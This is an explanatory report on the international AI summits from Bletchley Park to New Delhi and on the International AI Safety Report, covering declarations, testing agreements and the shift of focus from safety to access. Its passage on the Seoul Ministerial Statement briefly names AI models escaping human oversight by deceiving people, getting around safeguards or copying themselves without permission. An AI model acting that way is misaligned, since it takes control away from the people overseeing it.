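# The international AI summits and the International AI Safety Report: record, criticism and future

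## What are the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with each other and with AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has said it will host another in 2028. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific review of what the most advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. That review became the International AI Safety Report (the Report). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

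### General-purpose AI and frontier AI

The Report covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the second full edition as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and summarises medical papers, as well as image generators and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with limited human oversight. A program that only flags suspicious card payments would not qualify.

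Developers build these systems through deep learning. A model is a large network of numerical weights. During training, it processes huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Engineers do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and it sometimes develops abilities they did not predict.

Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13, according to *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. Most governments at an AI summit are therefore discussing systems made by foreign companies.

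Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and to specialised systems that could do similarly serious harm. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Governments single out frontier AI because its abilities are the hardest to foresee. They worry about its use in cyberattacks and in biology, and about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

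### How a summit works

The host government convenes a summit, picks its theme and decides whom to invite. The British government published five objectives for the Bletchley Park summit two months ahead. It brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society (charities, campaign groups and think tanks), according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration on the first day. The second day included a smaller session on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China, which had endorsed the declaration, is not on that list.

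The Seoul summit opened with a virtual session for leaders, which the two co-chairs had planned in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, and ministers met in the city the next day. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

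Later hosts ran much larger events. The Paris summit drew participants from over 100 countries, and about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. India also opened its summit to the general public. But access still depended on the host. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that civil society groups could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke before heads of state and company executives.

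No treaty or charter created the series, and no permanent secretariat runs it. As Hickok and colleagues point out, it also has no transparent procedure for choosing hosts and no multi-year agenda. Switzerland became the next host when its president, Guy Parmelin, told the New Delhi summit that his country was ready, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). That left 16 months to prepare. Parmelin named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, and the Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). A month after the announcement, Hickok and colleagues still regarded the Emirati plans as unconfirmed.

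The table lists the four past summits and the two to come. The Geneva entry is based on the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Place | Dates | Host | Official name or theme | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
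| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | Geneva AI Summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Still to come |
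| United Arab Emirates | 2028, dates open | United Arab Emirates | Theme open | Still to come |

### What a declaration is

Each summit so far has ended with at least one declaration or statement. Governments endorse these texts as political statements, which are not legally binding. A treaty is binding because a state formally accepts its obligations, usually by signing the text and then ratifying it at home. Summit declarations are not ratified, and their wording avoids obligation. In the Bletchley Park declaration, governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve to work together". That declaration contains no reporting duty or penalty, and it leaves each country free to regulate AI according to its own circumstances and laws.

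Officials also treat the later texts as non-binding. When the EU prepared to endorse the Paris statement, staff filed the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) under the heading "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument). The New Delhi Declaration, published in full by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

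Because a declaration creates no legal duties, governments can join late or decline to sign with few consequences. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, although 58 other countries did. Both later endorsed the New Delhi text. The list of New Delhi endorsers grew after the event, from 86 countries and two international organisations in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) to 90 countries and two organisations on the Indian ministry's list.

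Promises by companies are not legally binding either. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI developers agreed to publish and follow safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks as their models become more capable. The leaders in Seoul only "note" these commitments in their declaration. Legal duties have to come from other sources, chiefly national and EU legislation. Bengio and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

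A non-binding text can still lead to practical work, and the clearest example besides the Report is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Governments want such bodies because developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do and have commercial reasons not to share that knowledge. Britain presented the world's first at Bletchley Park and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States, Japan and Singapore set up others. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU stated their intention to link these institutes in an international network. The UK government listed what the network's members would share, including information about safety incidents and about the abilities, limitations and risks of models.

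### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report at the time of the Bletchley summit, and all the countries present welcomed the plan. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. Between full editions, the team issues shorter Key Updates on recent developments. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel reviews the drafts, but the writers keep control of the text. Staff at the AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. No treaty requires anyone to produce the Report or act on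 it.

The Report is a scientific assessment, an organised expert review of existing research for decision-makers. An ordinary research paper presents a new result, whereas experts writing an assessment gather hundreds of such results, judge how much weight each deserves, and set out where experts agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. The usual model is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence but make no policy recommendations, leaving the choice of measures to governments.

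The International AI Safety Report aims to ease what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to harm. Because the dilemma is most severe where least is known, the 2026 edition covers only emerging risks, which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these, such as criminal use of AI-generated content, have already caused harm that researchers can document. For others, the evidence consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

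### Other international forums

Governments also discuss AI in other forums, which the summit texts often mention. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, runs the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, maintains AI principles dating from 2019 and gathers evidence on national AI policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in 2025 to report every year on the capabilities, risks and effects of AI, as L'Express explained in *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

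The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's Global Dialogue, so that governments could discuss it there. Its members serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, and plan a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

### Two decisions for governments

Governments now have to decide whether the summits should continue and, if so, in what form. The last announced host is the United Arab Emirates, in 2028, and no other country is obliged to volunteer. No body checks at each summit what became of the promises made at the previous one. The Swiss government appears to see a problem here. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) paraphrases Albert Rösti, the minister who opened a UN technology conference in Geneva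 in July 2026, as saying that Switzerland wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI. The summits' future is a more pressing question because every UN member state already has a seat at the Global Dialogue.

The governments that support the Report also have to decide whether a voluntary report should continue beside the UN panel. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. He and his colleagues dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition, partly to complement the panel's broader work. The two still overlap considerably. The panel's seven areas of study include security and advances in AI science, and its members describe much the same evidence dilemma, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Once the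 panel's fuller report appears, the governments will have to judge what a separate assessment of frontier risks still gives them.

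## What did governments agree at Bletchley and Seoul?

The first two AI summits produced five texts recording agreements between governments, two from Bletchley Park in November 2023 and three from Seoul in May 2024. China joined only the first and most general. The same ten countries and the EU agreed to three of the others.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of frontier AI and the need to study them together |
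| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Testing new models before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks, and thresholds for recognising them |

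### Why Britain called the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave his reasons a week beforehand in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that only the companies building the most advanced models were testing them for safety. Even those companies, he said, did not always know what their models might become able to do, and they had an incentive to build quickly. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework", and he argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The dangers he listed included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, loss of control.

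Sunak did not propose new laws, asking how a government could write sensible rules for something it did not yet fully understand. He preferred to build expertise inside the state, and had already put £100 million into a taskforce. The summit was meant to build understanding between countries too, by getting them to agree on what the risks were. Sunak also had an economic motive, since he expected leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment. UKTN, a technology news site, reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

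*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the organisers limited the agenda to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. It says British officials justified this by pointing out that the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative on applied AI research) mostly dealt with other aspects of AI.

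The Bletchley summit's attendees included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted their presence as a success for Sunak.

### The dispute over inviting China

Britain's invitation to China became public in September 2023, shortly after the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act strained relations. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended it by calling China one of the leading nations in AI, as LBC reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. According to The Independent, she warned that Beijing saw AI as a means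 of state control, and said that no reasonable person would expect China to keep an agreement made at such a summit. Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

China had reservations too. In October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips, and the next day President Xi Jinping presented an initiative on global AI governance that opposed such barriers. Two days before the summit, it was still unclear whether a Chinese delegation would come, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

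Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. He offered to help build a global governance framework and called for a system for testing and assessing AI, Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop the technology. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took the remark about nations' rights as an allusion to American chip controls, Henshall reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023).

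China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second day, Britain left China off the list of "like-minded" participants at Sunak's meeting. Wu did not appear in the group photograph, but his ministry later said he had attended. The ministry would not explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and a British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

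A year later a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, called the invitation politically difficult but correct. Sunak had been right that China would sign something. Truss's prediction was about whether China would keep its word, and the Declaration requires so little of its signatories that it hardly tests that prediction. The experts who spoke to Henshall disagreed about what could follow. Drexel thought real cooperation between the United States and China was unlikely. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite bad relations.

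### What the Bletchley Declaration covers

The text on the UK government's website begins with AI that people already encounter in housing, employment, education, health care and the courts. The governments list fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight among the issues that need attention, and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

The Bletchley Declaration also identifies "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. People might deliberately misuse a highly capable model, or its developers might fail to make it act as they intend. Governments accept that the most significant capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

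The Declaration contains a work plan only for frontier risks. Governments agreed to identify the risks that concern them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own risk-based policies, cooperating "as appropriate". Those policies were to include more transparency from developers, better ways to measure what models can do, and more public-sector expertise. For the wider harms, governments mostly welcomed work under way elsewhere.

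### Testing models before release

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and companies to test new models before release. The UK government's statement as chair of the session is much more cautious. In it, participants recognised the importance of working together on testing. They agreed that developers are responsible for testing their own models, and that governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate them too. The tests should take place before and after release and cover threats to national security, public safety and society.

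Governments said they "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing. They also said they "plan to" share results with other countries where a company will release the model, if they could do so safely. The statement does not require a company to hand over a model, wait for the results or hold back a model that performs badly. It also makes the country where the developer builds the model mainly responsible for overseeing outside evaluation. Most of the ten companies were American, so the arrangement depended heavily on the US government.

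The chair's summary, the UK government's own account of the summit, goes a little further. It records that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but does not define "appropriate" or specify how much access the testers would get.

Participants also discussed stronger measures but left them for the summits in South Korea and France. Several thought governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. One proposal was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, perhaps only for models above a certain level of capability. Such a model would have to pass "gates" before release. Others suggested that governments should test models early in training, or set limits on how often a system may fail. No government committed to any of these ideas.

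### Criticism of the Bletchley summit

Much of the criticism was about scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that defining AI safety mainly through extreme risks would put every existing system outside international governance, and would direct attention and money to speculative dangers while current systems were already doing harm. The organisers replied that other forums covered current harms and that governments could deal with both. According to the UK government's summary, participants asked for current harms, such as false stories about election candidates and biased decisions, to receive the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The Declaration still supports part of the criticism, because governments acknowledged those harms at some length but planned work only on frontier risks.

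The guest list also drew criticism. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the researcher Stephanie Hare complained that it left out trade unions, civil liberties groups, children's rights organisations, and people from policing, health care and other fields where AI was already causing harm. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, had said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that the organisers wanted a focused discussion with about 100 people, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The government also held preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and told the UK Parliament afterwards that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain. Hare did not think such events could replace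 attending the summit.

The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. These groups could take part in the first day's discussions, but the testing statement lists only governments and companies as participants.

Other critics thought the companies had too much influence. Byline Times (2023) described the summit as apparently "hijacked" by big technology firms, and complained nine days before it opened that the public could not find out who would attend or what the government expected to achieve. The government did publish a list of attendees before the summit, and UKTN counted 40 industry and related organisations on it, half of them with headquarters in the United States. These numbers do not show that companies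 shaped the wording of any text, but the companies did have bargaining power. Sunak had decided against legislation, so British officials could test a model only if its developer let them. He publicly thanked the companies for giving Britain "privileged access".

### How Britain and South Korea shared the Seoul summit

At Bletchley Park, South Korea agreed to co-host what the organisers called a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to hold the next full meeting. Only the leaders' session, which President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired, was virtual. The two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, hosted the ministers' meeting at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. Asia Business Daily reported that 21 delegations and 22 senior figures from companies attended.

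The Seoul organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. South Korea's foreign ministry also ran its own event, the AI Global Forum, at the same venue on the second day, with mostly the same people.

Sharing the work kept Britain involved in the summits it had started and let South Korea change the agenda. Yoon told the opening session that Seoul would expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. The leaders adopted this in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". To them, inclusivity partly means narrowing the gap between countries with and without access to AI.

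Some of Bletchley's critics had wanted a broader agenda, but when Seoul added topics, sceptics complained that these diluted the one focus that had set the series apart from other international meetings on AI. CSIS saw some merit in this complaint and noted that attendance and press coverage had fallen, though it thought this was to be expected of a mini summit.

### Safety science and separate announcements

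The leaders attached a second text to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It refers to the Bletchley testing statement, in which the same governments had hoped to work towards shared methods of testing. In Seoul they said they needed these methods because they wanted a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible" body of evidence to guide policy. If two countries test the same model in different ways, they may get different results and be unable to tell whether the model or the method is responsible.

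Governments wrote only that their cooperation "may include" exchanging information, building evaluations and data sets together, and sharing technical resources. They set no budget or deadline, and the firmest part of the text is a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

Some of the best-known results of the two summits were announcements by individual governments or companies, which no other country had to approve. Britain launched its AI safety institute, and the United States announced one too. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies days before Bletchley, and a larger group of developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major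 Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published a strategy for the American institute during the Seoul summit and said she would gather the institutes in San Francisco later that year.

The Report falls somewhere in between, because it was a British project that every country at Bletchley supported. It is also the clearest case of one summit commissioning work that the next could use, since an interim edition was ready for Seoul.

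### Severe risks and thresholds

The most specific promise of either summit is in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government has published in full. Ministers described two kinds of capability that could make a model's risks severe. The first is the ability to give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The second is the model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

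A threshold is a line drawn in advance between an acceptable level of risk and a severe one. Suppose that testers switch off a model's safeguards and ask people without scientific training to plan a chemical attack with its help. The model is below the line if they do no better than people using a search engine, and above it if they produce a workable plan. Testing without safeguards measures how much harm the model could do if its protections failed or someone removed them. The ministers used the same idea when they asked at what point risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A shared threshold would let governments and developers recognise a dangerous model by the same standard, before an accident or an attack showed that it was dangerous.

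Such a line is hard to draw because a model's abilities are only part of the risk. The ministers also listed how well its safeguards resist attack, how people are likely to use or misuse it, what other systems it connects to and how many people it reaches. They did not suggest how to weigh these factors.

The ministers in Seoul said that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit. This gave the work a rough deadline, which most summit promises lack. But they made no country or organisation responsible for it and did not say what a government or company should do once a model crosses a threshold. Participants at Bletchley had discussed capability thresholds as possible gates that could stop a release,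 but the ministers in Seoul did not include such gates.

China was not among the 27 countries that backed the statement, as the law firm Freshfields pointed out. It had taken part in the ministers' sessions, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 national governments as participants. Of these, only China did not join the statement. Any thresholds that came out of the process would therefore have lacked the support of the country with the second-largest AI industry.

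The proposals also depended on France making time for them at the next summit. French officials told CSIS after Seoul that safety would be one of five topics there.

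## Why did the agenda widen in Paris and New Delhi?

The French organisers made safety one topic among several, as they had told CSIS they planned to. The summit that opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February 2025 had five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India chose seven themes for the New Delhi summit a year later, and neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the summit's declaration.

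### What France wanted

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: access to independent and reliable AI for many more people, less environmental damage from AI, and effective and inclusive global governance. More than 800 people from companies, research and non-governmental organisations took part in contact groups, which met regularly from the summer of 2024.

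A working group on governance, made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The group looked for points of agreement and tried to map everything that AI governance has to cover. Safety frameworks were one of many topics, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines.

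In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the hosts justified the broad programme by citing their consultation of 800 companies and civil society organisations. They reported that people around the world wanted to help design and govern AI rather than passively consume it. The hosts also promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" and a showcase of 50 projects that served the UN's development goals.

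France also had commercial reasons. The organisers hoped the summit would bring investment to European AI companies and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, as the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron promoted French nuclear power to the AI industry, which needs a lot of electricity, and the programme included a business day for companies and investors. Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact* reported that France and the EU were increasing their investment in AI.

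### The Paris statement

The governments that signed the Paris statement set six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. The most ambitious new body they announced was a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", meant to support existing projects and help countries with data, models, computing power, auditing and finance. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The statement contains no budget for any of these.

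Frontier safety gets one short passage. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (the reliability of what people read and see) and keep working on transparency. They also reaffirmed their commitment to set up the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which existed yet.

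The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 signatory countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Many news reports gave the number of countries as 60, which matches the list only if those two bodies are counted as countries.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on its second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the United States would keep its AI technology the world's standard, avoid "excessive regulation", keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure that AI created jobs for American workers. He complained that EU rules on online content and data protection burdened American companies, and said the United States would not accept foreign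 governments "tightening the screws" on them.

Vance said that no one would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that he was not dismissing every safety concern (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). The German broadcaster DW reported that he left after speaking and missed Macron's closing address. Macron agreed that Europe should cut red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without regulation.

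The US government declined to explain why it did not sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. LBC mentioned reports that American officials objected to some of the wording, which included "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Vance's dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation, since the statement would not have regulated any American company.

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. In March the technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that British negotiators had worked hard on the text but had failed to reach agreement on all of it. She added that Britain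 had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Nobody outside the negotiations could tell which passages Britain had objected to. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement the government would disagree with. In April a member of the House of Lords asked which words Britain had wanted to remove, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to send her the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). When another peer raised the matter in July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the two original objections almost word for word in a letter and did not identify a passage.

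British reactions were mixed. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal endangered Britain's reputation for safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it wanted British companies to keep working closely with American ones.

### Did Paris push safety aside?

The summit texts give some support to the view that the wider agenda reduced attention to safety. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the French summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control. Britain, which had started the summit series, also complained about national security, which lends further support to this view.

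Some Americans thought the change was overdue but credited Vance for it. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, contrasted his speech with the safety focus of the British and Korean summits and called it "a much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European-style precaution. Neither was praising France's programme, which included a good deal about rules.

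The better defence of Paris is that it took up questions the earlier summits had neglected. Electricity demand and changes in the job market affect countries that will never train a frontier model, and those countries were barely involved at Bletchley. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) described the Paris statement as building on the two earlier declarations.

This defence justifies adding topics, but it does not explain why the work on thresholds disappeared from the text. Governments could have kept it alongside the new subjects. In Seoul, they had discussed inclusivity and innovation and still produced a detailed statement on severe risks.

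### What India changed

New Delhi was the first summit in the Global South, a loose term for the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It was also far bigger than earlier summits. Hundreds of thousands of people attended, including the leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. China endorsed the declaration, but one participant quoted in the same source found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday.

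India organised the declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras. Under each one, governments recognised or took note of at least one voluntary project.

| Theme | Voluntary projects |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on affordable access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
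| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

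When governments "take note" of a project in a diplomatic text, they acknowledge that it exists without promising to join it or pay for it, which is about the least they can do. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments anywhere in the declaration.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that companies made two separate voluntary commitments, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These were on sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and on testing whether models work well in more languages and cultural settings. Both are useful to a country like India, where people speak hundreds of languages, but neither deals with severe risks, the subject of the Seoul commitments.

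*91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration after the summit, by 24 February. Colombia joined later, completing the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The only two organisations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

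Many people had hoped that India would find a way for middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI companies, to shape the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them left with mixed feelings after a week that produced much investment but few binding commitments. EnterpriseAM was more positive, arguing that India's emphasis on sharing computing power gave the Global South a way to build its own technology and not just consume other people's. The declaration's charter on access comes closest to this idea, but it does not oblige anyone to supply computing power.

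### The four declarations compared

The table compares what governments wrote on five points at each summit. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration with the ministers' statement because the ministers dealt with severe risks in much more detail.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models escaping human oversight | None named; "risks of AI to information integrity" | None named; "potential security aspects" |
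| Human rights | One of the issues to address | One of the aims of cooperation | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| Access to AI | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Narrowing the gap between countries, as part of inclusivity | First of six priorities | Main subject of the text |
| Company duties | Frontier developers have a strong responsibility for safety | Leaders "note" the companies' new safety commitments | Governments "note" the earlier commitments | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
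| Follow-up | A scientific report and further summits | Threshold proposals before the French summit | A list of other meetings | "continued cooperation" |

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, access to AI replaced severe risks as the main focus. At Bletchley, governments planned joint work on frontier risks and mentioned developing countries mostly in passing. In New Delhi, they wrote at length about affordable access, but on the dangers of AI they agreed only that a better understanding of security "remains important".

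The language on human rights was strongest in Paris, where governments also mentioned gender equality, humanitarian law and consumer protection. They dropped all of this in New Delhi. The wider agenda cannot explain the omission, because Paris had a wide agenda too.

Governments steadily expected less of companies. At Bletchley, they told frontier developers that safety was their responsibility and encouraged them to be open about how they managed dangerous capabilities. In New Delhi, governments said they "recognize the importance" of voluntary measures led by industry, but asked for none in particular.

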